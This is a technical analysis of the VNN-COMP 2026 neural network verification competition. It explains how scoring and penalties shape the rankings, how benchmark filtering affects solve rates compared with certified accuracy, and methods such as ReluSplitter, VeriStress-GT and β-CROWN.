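It makes sense to give counterexamples the same credit as proofs because engineers benefit from learning that a property fails. The penalty discourages guessing. If a tool's answer is right with probability p, the expected gain is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. The penalty works only if someone notices the wrong answers, and often nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept it if it holds up. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

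Some of the organisers also compete. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belong to teams that entered, though none is on the winning team. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, alone or with partners, but this does not seem to have given it an advantage. Its tool, α,β-CROWN, got the full score on all 17 benchmarks that others proposed and dropped points on only three of the seven its team proposed.

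### From points to a score

For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points and compare the sum with the best one:

> benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the highest points of any tool)

In the published tables, a negative sum gives a score of zero. The total score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so a tool that came first on every benchmark in 2026 would have scored 2,400.

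The cGAN benchmark is small enough to examine in full. Its networks generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from that image. The task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The table lists the 2026 results.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Incorrect | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 | 200 | 100.0 |
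| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 | 200 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 | 190 | 95.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 | 160 | 80.0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 | 110 | 55.0 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 0 | 70 | 35.0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 | 60 | 30.0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 2 | −110 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 18 | −2,700 | 0 |

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, solved 19 of the 21 instances, which earned 190 points. It lost 300 points for its two incorrect results, so it finished with −110 points and a score of 0. nnenum solved one instance, by finding a counterexample. Its 10 points are 5% of the best tool's 200, so it scored 5.0. If SobolBox had answered "unknown" on the two instances it got wrong, it would have scored 95.0, level with PyRAT.

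The same mistake lowers a tool's score much more on a small benchmark than on a large one. With 21 instances, a tool that gets two wrong can't finish above zero, because the other 19 are worth only 190 points. On safeNLP, a tool with two wrong answers and 1,078 right ones would still score 97.0. A false proof is just as serious in either benchmark, so this difference is a side effect of the formula. Once a score reaches zero, further mistakes don't lower it. On cGAN, Agate had 18 incorrect results and SobolBox had two, but they received the same score. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Agate had 955 incorrect results in all, and its total score was zero despite 254 correct proofs.

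SobolBox's "verified" results aren't proofs, so its score of zero is less harsh than it may look. The tool samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports "verified" if no output within the range it has found would violate the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 204 of them in 2026 because no other tool produced a counterexample. SobolBox scored 100 this way on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench, and those scores are more misleading than the zero for anyone who needs a guarantee.

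Penalties also changed the order near the top. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth with 94 incorrect results. On safeNLP it earned 9,630 points for solving 963 instances but lost 12,900 for 86 incorrect results. The other eight left it with no points on a second benchmark. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, its total would have been about 1,866 instead of 1,725.5, enough to overtake PyRAT for third place.

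### Total scores and solved counts

The overall results, with the number of instances each tool solved, were as follows.

| Tool | Total score | Solved | Verified | Falsified | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
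| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, solved 57 more instances than NNV but finished two places below it. Neither tool had any incorrect results, so penalties don't explain the ranking. Bright supports fewer kinds of network and earned points on 11 benchmarks, while NNV earned points on 19. Bright equalled or beat NNV on each of those 11, solving 2,048 instances to NNV's 1,794 and scoring 1,000.5 points to NNV's 811 or so. NNV solved only 197 instances on the other eight benchmarks, but they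 earned it about 339 points, which put it about 150 points ahead overall.

The total score therefore rewards a tool for handling many kinds of problem, even badly, more than the solved count does. On this evidence, Bright is a better choice than NNV for verifying ordinary ReLU image classifiers, although NNV ranks higher.

The two totals differ because the score gives every benchmark the same weight. safeNLP has 32% of the instances but only a twenty-fourth of the available score. Each of its instances is worth at most 0.09 points, while an instance of cersyve, a benchmark of 12 properties of safety certificates for control systems, is worth 8.3. It isn't clear that either weighting is right. A plain count would give a third of the weight to two small text classifiers because their instances are short enough for 1,080 to fit into six hours. Equal weights avoid that but depend on how people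 divide problems into benchmarks. For example, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet count as two benchmarks, although they come from the same team and use very similar networks.

Weighting the benchmarks equally also accounted for much of the gap between the top two tools. α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 38.9 of those points came from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. These networks restrict weights or activations to +1 and −1, and only one other tool scored on them. Both leaders had the full score on 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

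Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. It had no recorded incorrect results. Vibecheck combines methods that other verifiers already used with a branch-and-bound solver that its makers say may be new.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, as a baseline. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if that fails, without ever splitting the problem into pieces. It ran without a graphics processor and still solved 1,551 instances, 46% of the total. Its attack found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner. On malbeware, the benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances.

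Nearly half of all the instances need none of the more advanced methods, so α,β-CROWN's solve rate of 93.8% is less impressive than it sounds. The tools differ more in proofs than in counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 17% more counterexamples than SuperSimple but completed more than 3.5 times as many proofs. Kaulen says the baseline is meant partly to find benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate modern verifiers, and malbeware is clearly one of them.

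### Why scores from different years don't compare

A tool's score on a benchmark depends on how well the best entrant did. On the vision transformer benchmark in 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN verified 123 and scored 61.5, while Vibecheck verified 111 and scored 55.5. If ACT had not entered, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 90.2 with the same results.

A new entrant can reverse the order of two other tools. In an invented example with two benchmarks, tool A solves 50 instances of the first and 20 of the second, while tool B solves 30 of each. A scores 100 + 66.7 = 166.7 and B scores 60 + 100 = 160, so A is ahead. Then tool C enters and solves 100 instances of the first benchmark and none of the second. A's score falls to 50 + 66.7 = 116.7 and B's to 30 + 100 = 130, which puts B ahead. Their total solved counts would stay at 70 for A and 60 for B whoever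 else took part.

The set of benchmarks also changes. The regular track had 12 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible total doubled in two years. This makes totals hard to compare across years, and rankings are just as hard to compare. The next table lists the six tools that entered all three years.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
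| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Tools ranked | 8 | 7 | 13 |

NNV placed fifth in both years, which was near the bottom in 2025 but in the upper half in 2026. NeuralSAT fell from second in 2025 to fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. Unless the listed version is out of date, the fall was due entirely to changes in the other entrants, the benchmarks and the rules.

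The rules have changed a good deal. In 2021, a tool earned 10 points for a counterexample if random tests and simple attacks had failed to find one, and one point otherwise. It lost 100 points for an incorrect result. The fastest tool on each instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one. Times under a second counted as one second, and tools within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equally fast.

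Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that 2024 was the first year in which the organisers awarded no time bonus. The penalty had risen to 150 points since 2022, and every valid counterexample earned the full 10 points. Also in 2024, the organisers first split the competition into a regular and an extended track. In 2026 they tightened the check on counterexamples, whose inputs must now satisfy the specification exactly.

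The change for easy counterexamples probably matters most. SuperSimple's simple attack found 1,007 counterexamples in 2026, so under the 2021 rule most of the counterexamples in the table above would have earned one point instead of ten. The effect would have been largest for tools such as Vanderbilt University's n2v, where counterexamples make up 62% of the solved instances. The old rule did more to reward difficult work, but the present one is simpler and doesn't require anyone to decide which attacks count as simple.

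Small scoring choices can change a tool's rank. In 2024, some tools wrote the wrong network output, or none, into their counterexample files, and the rules didn't specify how to treat these files. The organisers decided to check only the inputs, and published a second ranking that penalised the faulty files. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative scoring scheme, under which NNV and nnenum would have swapped places.

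Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Until such benchmarks exist, the total scores can show which tool did best in a given year, but not how much verifiers have improved.

### What the cactus plots add and what they hide

Since the time bonus ended, speed has not affected a tool's score as long as the tool meets the timeout. On one instance from Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark of image classifiers from certified training, Vibecheck finished verification in 75 seconds, α,β-CROWN in 181 and NeuralSAT in 531. Each tool earned 10 points for it. The report shows speed in cactus plots, one for each benchmark and one for all the instances together.

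The curves don't show which instances a tool solved. On Challenging Certified Training, the curve for α,β-CROWN ends at 38 instances, Vibecheck's at 33 and NeuralSAT's at 20. NeuralSAT could still help a user of Vibecheck, because the report's table of individual runtimes shows that it verified two instances that Vibecheck left undecided, one in 82 seconds and the other in 373. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds that no other tool found, including α,β-CROWN.

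Another problem is that the plot for all the instances mixes very different timeouts. Every instance counts equally, so safeNLP makes up about a third of the winner's curve, and that third lies entirely below 20 seconds. The steep part on the right comes only from benchmarks with longer timeouts, so where a curve starts to rise depends partly on how the proposers divided their six hours. The curves also don't show whether a tool timed out on its unsolved instances or gave wrong answers, so NeuralSAT's 94 mistakes can't be seen in the plot.

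### Which verifiers complement each other

A ranking is useful to someone who can run only one verifier on every problem, but for anyone who can run several, it matters more whether they solve different instances. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) studied this outside the competition in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They assembled a new set of 79 networks and ran several CPU-based and GPU-based verifiers on a broad range of local robustness properties. They took the position of a practitioner, whereas developers at VNN-COMP carefully adapt their tools to the benchmarks.

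They found that no single verifier was best on every instance. Because different verifiers did well on different instances, a portfolio (a set of verifiers that a user runs together or chooses between) could be more efficient than any one of them. They also confirmed that most verifiers supported only ReLU networks, which limits the choice for people using other kinds of network.

A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that a portfolio of tools would lose without it. Suppose tool A solves the first eight of ten instances, tool B solves the first seven, and tool C solves only the last two. Without A, the portfolio would lose one instance, because B solves the other seven. It would lose none without B and two without C. C therefore has the largest marginal contribution, even though it solves the fewest instances.

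However, marginal contribution counts only the instances that no other verifier solves. B gets no credit for solving seven instances because A solves them too, and two excellent verifiers that solved exactly the same instances would both have a marginal contribution of zero. König and colleagues therefore also used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A tool's Shapley value is the number of new instances it adds when it joins the portfolio, averaged over every possible order of adding the tools.

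When the quantity is the number of instances solved, the average gives each solved instance one point, shared equally among the tools that solve it. A and B share the first seven instances, so they get 3.5 points each. A also gets a full point for the eighth, which only it solves, and C gets two points for the last two. The values are 4.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 2 for C, which add up to the ten instances solved. Shapley values, like the competition's scores, depend on which other tools are compared, but Shapley values are meant to measure a tool's contribution relative to the others.

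The study appeared in 2024, before the two latest competitions, and the 2026 results suggest that a portfolio would now help less. α,β-CROWN solved all but 209 of the 3,373 instances, so combining it with other tools could raise its solve rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. Of those 209, 77 belong to the vision transformer benchmark, where only ACT reported more proofs than α,β-CROWN. On the other 23 benchmarks, other tools could add at most 132 instances, some of which may be unsolvable with any current tool.

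This doesn't necessarily contradict König and colleagues. α,β-CROWN has gained new methods since 2024, and several tools can solve many of the competition's instances, which leaves few where the tools could complement each other. Tuning probably matters too. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version of its tool for reproducing the competition results and asks people to use the main version for everything else. NNV's team says it tailors its approach to each benchmark. Practitioners with a new network don't get this help from the developers, so for them the tools may complement each other as much as they did in the 2024 study. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, is the best evidence that a tool can do well without such help, since its developers say it needs no tuning.

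Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as another aim for future competitions. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Holger Hoos on automated configuration of α,β-CROWN when discussing how complicated leading verifiers have become to set up. Automated configuration uses a search program, rather than a developer, to choose the settings. If the organisers gave every tool the same search with the same time budget, as the 2026 study of certified training did for training methods, the ranking would depend less on how much work each team put into tuning its tool for the benchmarks. It would also better reflect what a practitioner could expect.

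## CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks: which instances are counted

Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 test the local robustness of image classifiers, as papers on certified training do. One uses networks for CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in 100 classes. The other uses vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 61.5% of the vision transformer instances. The people who built the benchmarks deliberately left out the easier test images, so these percentages are not certified accuracies.

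### From test set to instance list

The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce its descriptions of them. For CIFAR-100, the team supplied two residual networks, the larger of them almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. For each network, it randomly chose 100 images from those that plain CROWN could not verify. Plain CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, neither optimises its bounds nor branches. Each instance has a timeout of 100 seconds, so the full set takes at most 5.6 hours, just under the competition's six-hour cap. The team kept the roughly 18% of instances that have counterexamples to help catch verifiers that report false proofs.

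Transformers are harder to verify than ordinary ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply and exponentiate values that all depend on the input. The team therefore made its two transformers very small, with two and three layers. They label 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered test images correctly, and the radius is 1/255. The team removed both the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those that projected gradient descent (PGD) could break. This attack changes the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and the team allowed it 100 steps and 1,000 restarts per image. The team then kept 100 random images for each network, again allowing 100 seconds to verify each one.

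The 2026 results were as follows. A dash means that the tool solved nothing on the transformers, and no tool found a counterexample there.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 verified | CIFAR-100 falsified | CIFAR-100 solve rate | Transformers verified | Transformers solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 123 | 61.5% |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 79.0% | 111 | 55.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 68.5% | 63 | 31.5% |
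| Bright | 89 | 33 | 61.0% | – | – |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 59.5% | 70 | 35.0% |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 52.5% | – | – |
| ACT | 35 | 14 | 24.5% | 200 | 100.0% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% | – | – |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 16.0% | 20 | 10.0% |

The effect of the filter is clearest for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, which completed 120 proofs on the malware benchmark but none on CIFAR-100. SuperSimple proves instances using CROWN and α-CROWN, a version that optimises the bounds. The α,β-CROWN team had already removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. α-CROWN might have proved some of the remaining instances, since α,β-CROWN finished several of them in under three seconds, but SuperSimple had no graphics processor and probably ran out of time.

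ACT's perfect result on the transformers calls for some caution, because ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100 and the attack filter removed almost every image that could expose a false proof. The α,β-CROWN team warns that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Why the solve rate says nothing about the test set

Suppose a quick method verifies a share q of the test set, an attack breaks another share, and a share h is left over. The benchmark is a random sample from h. If a verifier proves a share v of that sample, then

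> certified accuracy ≈ q + h · v.

A competition table gives v. Without q and h, it doesn't determine the certified accuracy.

The transformer with 59.78% clean accuracy can't have a certified accuracy above that figure. Its certified accuracy would be close to 60% if the quick method verified nearly all the correctly classified images, and close to zero if the attack broke nearly all of them. Even if α,β-CROWN's solve rate of 61.5% for the pair also applies to this network alone, it is compatible with both results and everything in between.

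A misclassified image is its own counterexample, yet only about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances have one. Few CIFAR-100 classifiers have an error rate that low, so the team probably also removed some or all of the misclassified images. Reconstructing the certified accuracy also requires knowing the rule for removing them.

Reading the percentage of solved instances as certified accuracy can be misleading, as a similarly filtered benchmark for TinyImageNet shows. α,β-CROWN proved 139 of its 200 instances, or 69.5%, while the certified accuracies quoted earlier for TinyImageNet were all below 30%. The networks differ, but the gap is probably mainly because networks like these misclassify more than half of the test images, and the benchmark can include few misclassified images.

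### A worked example

In an invented example, one verifier is run on a network with 1,000 test images. The network misclassifies 300 images, and an attack succeeds on another 100. Plain CROWN verifies 400, branch and bound verifies a further 120, and 80 remain undecided. Certified accuracy is therefore 52%. The next table shows how the solve rate changes as a benchmark designer removes one group after another.

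| Images kept | Number | Verified | Falsified | Solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 520 | 400 | 92.0% |
| Without misclassified images | 700 | 520 | 100 | 88.6% |
| Also without those CROWN verifies | 300 | 120 | 100 | 73.3% |
| Also without those the attack breaks | 200 | 120 | 0 | 60.0% |

The solve rate falls from 92% to 60%, although the network and the verifier are the same in every row. The verified share rises from 52% to 74%, falls to 40%, and then rises to 60%.

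Now suppose that better training makes the network easier to verify. Plain CROWN verifies 100 of the 120 images that previously needed branch and bound, and 20 of the 80 that were undecided. Certified accuracy rises from 52% to 54%, and the whole test set takes much less time to verify. But when the designer applies the same filters to the new network, only 80 images remain, and the verifier proves 20 of them. The solve rate drops from 60% to 25% even though the network is better, because the filters remove the 120 images that training made easy to verify.

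This could easily happen with real networks. According to the benchmark's description, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN, so the filter removes the images for which that training worked best. This does no harm when the organisers use the benchmark to compare verifiers, but it would be a mistake to use the solve rate to describe the networks.

### Why designers filter anyway

The argument for filtering is that most test images in a random sample don't help distinguish one verifier from another. They are either so easy that a quick bound or attack settles them, or so hard that no current tool can settle them in time.

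Suppose a second verifier matches the first on the invented network, except that it proves only 60 of the 120 images that need branch and bound. The two solve rates are then 92% and 86% on the full test set, but 60% and 30% on the filtered set. Filtering matters more under the six-hour cap, which allows only 216 instances at 100 seconds each. In a random sample of 200 test images, only about 40 would need more than plain CROWN or an attack, whereas all 200 do after filtering.

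The CIFAR-100 results also support the argument. Five tools, including SuperSimple, each found exactly 33 counterexamples but completed between 0 and 127 proofs, so nearly all the information about which of them is better comes from the proofs. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly, and that robust instances with difficult proofs are more informative about a verifier.

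This kind of filtering removes only the trivial images and keeps those that are too hard for current tools. On CIFAR-100, even the best tool left 40 of the 200 instances undecided. Keeping such hard instances is reasonable in a benchmark reused for several years, since an instance that no tool can solve today may help distinguish between tools later.

So filtering is justified for comparing verifiers, but if benchmark designers also published q and h, readers could calculate certified accuracy from the results. The designers would have to run the quick method and the attack on the whole test set, which takes far less computation than complete verification. In the invented example, q is 40% and h is 20%, so a verifier that verifies 60% of the images left after filtering has a certified accuracy of 40 + 20 × 0.6 = 52%.

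The estimate would be more precise than one from unfiltered images. With 100 random images from the whole test set, the standard error of the certified accuracy is about 5 percentage points. With 100 images from the filtered part, the standard error of v is also about 5 points, but the filtered part is only a fifth of the test set, so the standard error of the final figure is about 1 point.

### Filtering with one family of verifiers

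A filter based on CROWN removes the images that are easy for CROWN, which may not be easy for other methods. Suppose there are 100 robust images. Tool A can verify images 1 to 80, and its quick first stage handles images 1 to 50. Tool B can verify images 21 to 95, and its quick first stage handles images 46 to 95. On all 100 images, A leads 80 to 75.

If the designer filters with A's quick stage, images 51 to 100 remain. A verifies 30 of these 50 and B verifies 45. If the designer filters with B's quick stage, images 1 to 45 and 96 to 100 remain, and A verifies 45 while B verifies 25. Each filter hurts the tool it came from, because it removes the images that tool verifies easily and keeps the ones the other tool verifies easily.

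By this reasoning, the filter should have handicapped α,β-CROWN, and its team deserves some credit for proposing it. But training with CROWN also makes CROWN's bounds unusually tight on the resulting network, just as training with interval bounds favoured interval bounds in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. This probably helps verifiers built on CROWN even with the images that plain CROWN couldn't settle. α,β-CROWN came first on CIFAR-100, but that doesn't show which effect was larger.

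The direct way to test whether the ranking depends on the filter would be to filter the same test set again with a different quick method, such as one based on zonotopes (geometric shapes that CORA and PyRAT use to enclose a network's possible values). A more cautious designer could remove an image only when several unrelated methods verify it quickly. This would leave more easy instances in the benchmark but favour no family of tools.

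### Choosing the radius instead of the image

Designers can also control difficulty through the radius. For a correctly classified image, a quick bound usually succeeds if the radius is small enough, and an attack succeeds if it is large enough. The hard instances lie in between, in a range that differs from image to image.

In their 2019 article, Bunel and colleagues built data sets with a range of radii on the same, fairly small network. Earlier tests on convolutional networks had mostly used one fixed radius, so the difficulty of an instance depended mainly on the size of the network. Bunel and colleagues wanted to compare rules for choosing where to branch. On large networks, the linear programs that a verifier solves at each step can take so long that they hide the effect of the branching rule. Varying the radius on a small network gave them hard instances without this problem.

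The competition also allows benchmarks in which the radius varies between images. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) give the example of a benchmark with one classifier, 100 images and potentially different radii. When the radii differ, the solve rate isn't a certified accuracy at any single radius, even if the images are unfiltered.

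Some results still carry over from one radius to another. A proof at 3/255 also covers 1/255, because the larger region contains the smaller one, and a counterexample at 1/255 is also a counterexample at 3/255. Suppose a verifier proves one image robust at 1/255 and another at 3/255, finds a counterexample for a third at 2/255 and leaves a fourth undecided at 4/255. At 1/255, two of the four images are certified and the other two are unknown. At 3/255, one is certified, one has a counterexample and two are unknown. Certified accuracy at each radius is therefore known only as a range, which widens quickly when the radii differ a lot.

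### Making an instance harder without changing the function

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, takes an existing instance (a network and a property) and produces a second network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It rewrites stable ReLUs, which bounds alone can show to be always on or always off, so that the verifier may have to branch on them.

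The following identity shows how such a rewrite can work. For any number τ,

> ReLU(z) = ReLU( ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ ).

The identity holds because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) always equals t. Suppose z lies between 1 and 5 for every input within the radius. The ReLU on the left is then always on, so a verifier can treat it as the linear function z. With τ = 3, each of the two inner ReLUs on the right can be on or off, depending on the input. A verifier that bounds each of them separately with straight lines of slope ½ can only show that the result lies between z − 1 and z + 1, although it is exactly z. Splitting the problem at z = 3 restores the exact answer, but rewriting hundreds of ReLUs this way may create hundreds of new places to split.

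Rewriting an instance doesn't change its answer, because the function stays the same. Rewriting also has an advantage over filtering, which can find hard instances but can't create them.

The 2026 benchmark contains 120 instances. Its designers rewrote instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and OVAL21, which the competition also used in 2022. They gave the rewritten instances three times the original timeout. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, PyRAT 94, Bright 82 and SuperSimple 52. The benchmark therefore still separates the mid-ranked tools, but not the top two.

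Applying ReluSplitter to a whole classifier would leave clean accuracy and true robust accuracy unchanged, since every input would still get the same scores. But certified accuracy could fall, because the verifier would finish fewer proofs within a fixed timeout. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, even when the verifier, radius and test set are fixed.

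### Explaining why an instance is hard

Filters and rewrites both produce hard instances but reveal little about what makes them hard. Runtime is the usual measure of difficulty, and one 2026 benchmark selects its instances by runtime. But a timeout could come from loose bounds, a very small margin or a large network, and each requires a different improvement. Troxell and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for offering little beyond runtime, and note that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty.

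The VeriStress-GT framework instead uses networks built by hand so that their robustness is proved mathematically before any verifier runs. It has several constructors, each with settings that make its instances gradually harder.

One method of constructing instances controls the margin by finding the exact radius r at which robustness ends. For each wrong label, it solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest input change that makes that label's score equal the correct label's. The size of the smallest such change across all wrong labels is r. Any radius below r gives a robust instance, and a radius just below r leaves almost no room for loose bounds. This is the most exact way to set a separate radius for each image, but finding r is itself a hard verification problem, so the method is practical only for networks that an exact solver can handle.

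Another way to construct instances exploits loose bounds by using pairs of ReLUs that receive the same value s with different constants added. For example, ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5), with s between −1 and 1, is never negative because the first ReLU always receives the larger number. But a verifier that bounds the two separately gets a minimum of 0 for the first and a maximum of 0.5 for the second, so its lower bound on the difference is −0.5. If the correct label's score is this difference plus 0.1 and every other score is 0, the network is robust for every possible input, but the verifier's lower bound on the correct label's score is −0.4, which is too low to prove it. A designer can make the instance harder by adding more pairs or by reducing the added 0.1.

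Separate constructors produce large or deep networks. One puts a small network in front that maps every input within the radius to the same point, so the network behind it can be any size without affecting the answer. Another stacks convolutional blocks that each shrink any change to the input by at least a fixed factor. If every block reduces a change to at most 90% of its size, 20 blocks reduce it to at most about 12%. The instance is provably robust, but a verifier whose bounds loosen from layer to layer may fail to prove it. Other constructors do similar things for attention layers, which make vision transformers hard to verify.

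Troxell and colleagues then describe each instance by a Difficulty Profile, a set of quantities they can estimate, each capturing a different source of difficulty. A profile could show that a verifier has difficulty because its relaxations are loose, and not because the network behaves in complicated ways near the image. They ran five leading verifiers on their instances and found that different instances strain different parts of the verification process. They identify numerical reliability, the tightness of the bounds and the search method as targets for developers. Because the right answers were known in advance, the tests also exposed numerical problems and a bug in popular verifiers.

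Trained classifiers are unlikely to contain the long rows of perfectly matched ReLU pairs found in hand-built instances, and a developer could add a rule that recognises such pairs without improving the verifier on real networks. Profiles would be most useful for instances from trained networks, such as the CIFAR-100 images that remain after the CROWN filter. The filter shows only that plain CROWN failed on these images. A profile could help separate those with loose bounds from those with very little margin, which would stay difficult even with much tighter bounds.

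## Six networks measured both ways

Readers can't work out certified accuracy from a solve rate on a filtered benchmark unless they know what the filter removed. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen supplied most of that information for six networks. He ran one verifier on their full test sets, published the totals, and drew a VNN-COMP benchmark from the same images. A 2021 paper had also reported both measures for one verifier, but on different networks.

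### β-CROWN's two kinds of table

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced the algorithm behind the β in α,β-CROWN. Branch and bound splits a problem by fixing whether a ReLU is on or off, so each piece comes with a constraint, which plain bound propagation can't use. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs the smallest value of 2x − y on the piece where x − y ≥ 0. Plain bound propagation ignores the constraint and gives −3, although the true minimum is −1. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the constraint and bounds the result:

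> 2x − y − β(x − y) = (2 − β)x + (β − 1)y, with β ≥ 0.

On this piece x − y is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the value. The minimum of the new expression is therefore a valid lower bound for every β ≥ 0. With β = 0 the bound is −3 again, and with β = 1 it is −1, which is exact. The verifier improves β by gradient ascent and can stop at any point without losing soundness. Earlier verifiers handled these constraints with linear programming, which is slower and hard to run on graphics processors.

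Wang and colleagues first compared β-CROWN with other complete verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep. They tested 100 properties per network and allowed an hour for each property. With the better of two branching rules, β-CROWN timed out on 3, 2 and 0 properties. BaBSR, an older method based on linear programming, timed out on 36, 49 and 39. A cactus plot showed that β-CROWN solved over 90% of the properties within ten seconds.

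The average times in that comparison depend heavily on the timeouts. On the Base network, β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds. If each of the three timeouts counts as 3,600 seconds, they contribute 108 seconds of that average, and the other 97 properties averaged about 11 seconds. The figures for the other tools came from their authors or from the VNN-COMP 2020 report, so the times probably come from different machines.

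Wang and colleagues then stopped β-CROWN early and compared its certified accuracy with that of incomplete verifiers. They used 1,000 images for each of nine networks and 200 for each of another seven. One of the seven was an MNIST network trained on attacked images, which they tested at a radius of 0.3. Plain CROWN certified 1.0% of the images. SDP-FO, which uses a tighter relaxation, certified 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN certified 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image.

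Neither set of results determines the other. In the comparison of complete verifiers, each property has its own radius and concerns only one wrong label. A proof shows that the correct label scores higher than that one, but any of the other eight might still score higher than the correct label. The timeout rate also doesn't separate proofs from counterexamples. The certified accuracies cover every wrong label at a fixed radius, but they come from other networks and shorter runs, so they don't show how many of the 300 properties β-CROWN could settle in an hour.

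However, Wang and colleagues also report an upper bound on certified accuracy, so a solve rate can be calculated for the same images. The upper bound is the share of images that the network labels correctly both before and after an attack. Images that count towards the upper bound but not towards certified accuracy are undecided. The next table shows the calculation for four of the networks, in percent. Its solve rates count misclassified and successfully attacked images as falsified.

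| Network | Certified accuracy | Upper bound | Undecided | Solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, MLP 5 × 100 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 14.3 | 85.7 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 72.7 | 73.2 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 51.6 | 55.0 | 3.4 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The ResNet has by far the lowest certified accuracy and the highest solve rate. β-CROWN proved robustness for every image that the attack did not rule out, so none of the 1,000 images is undecided. The MLP's certified accuracy is almost three times as high, but one image in seven is undecided.

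### The six networks

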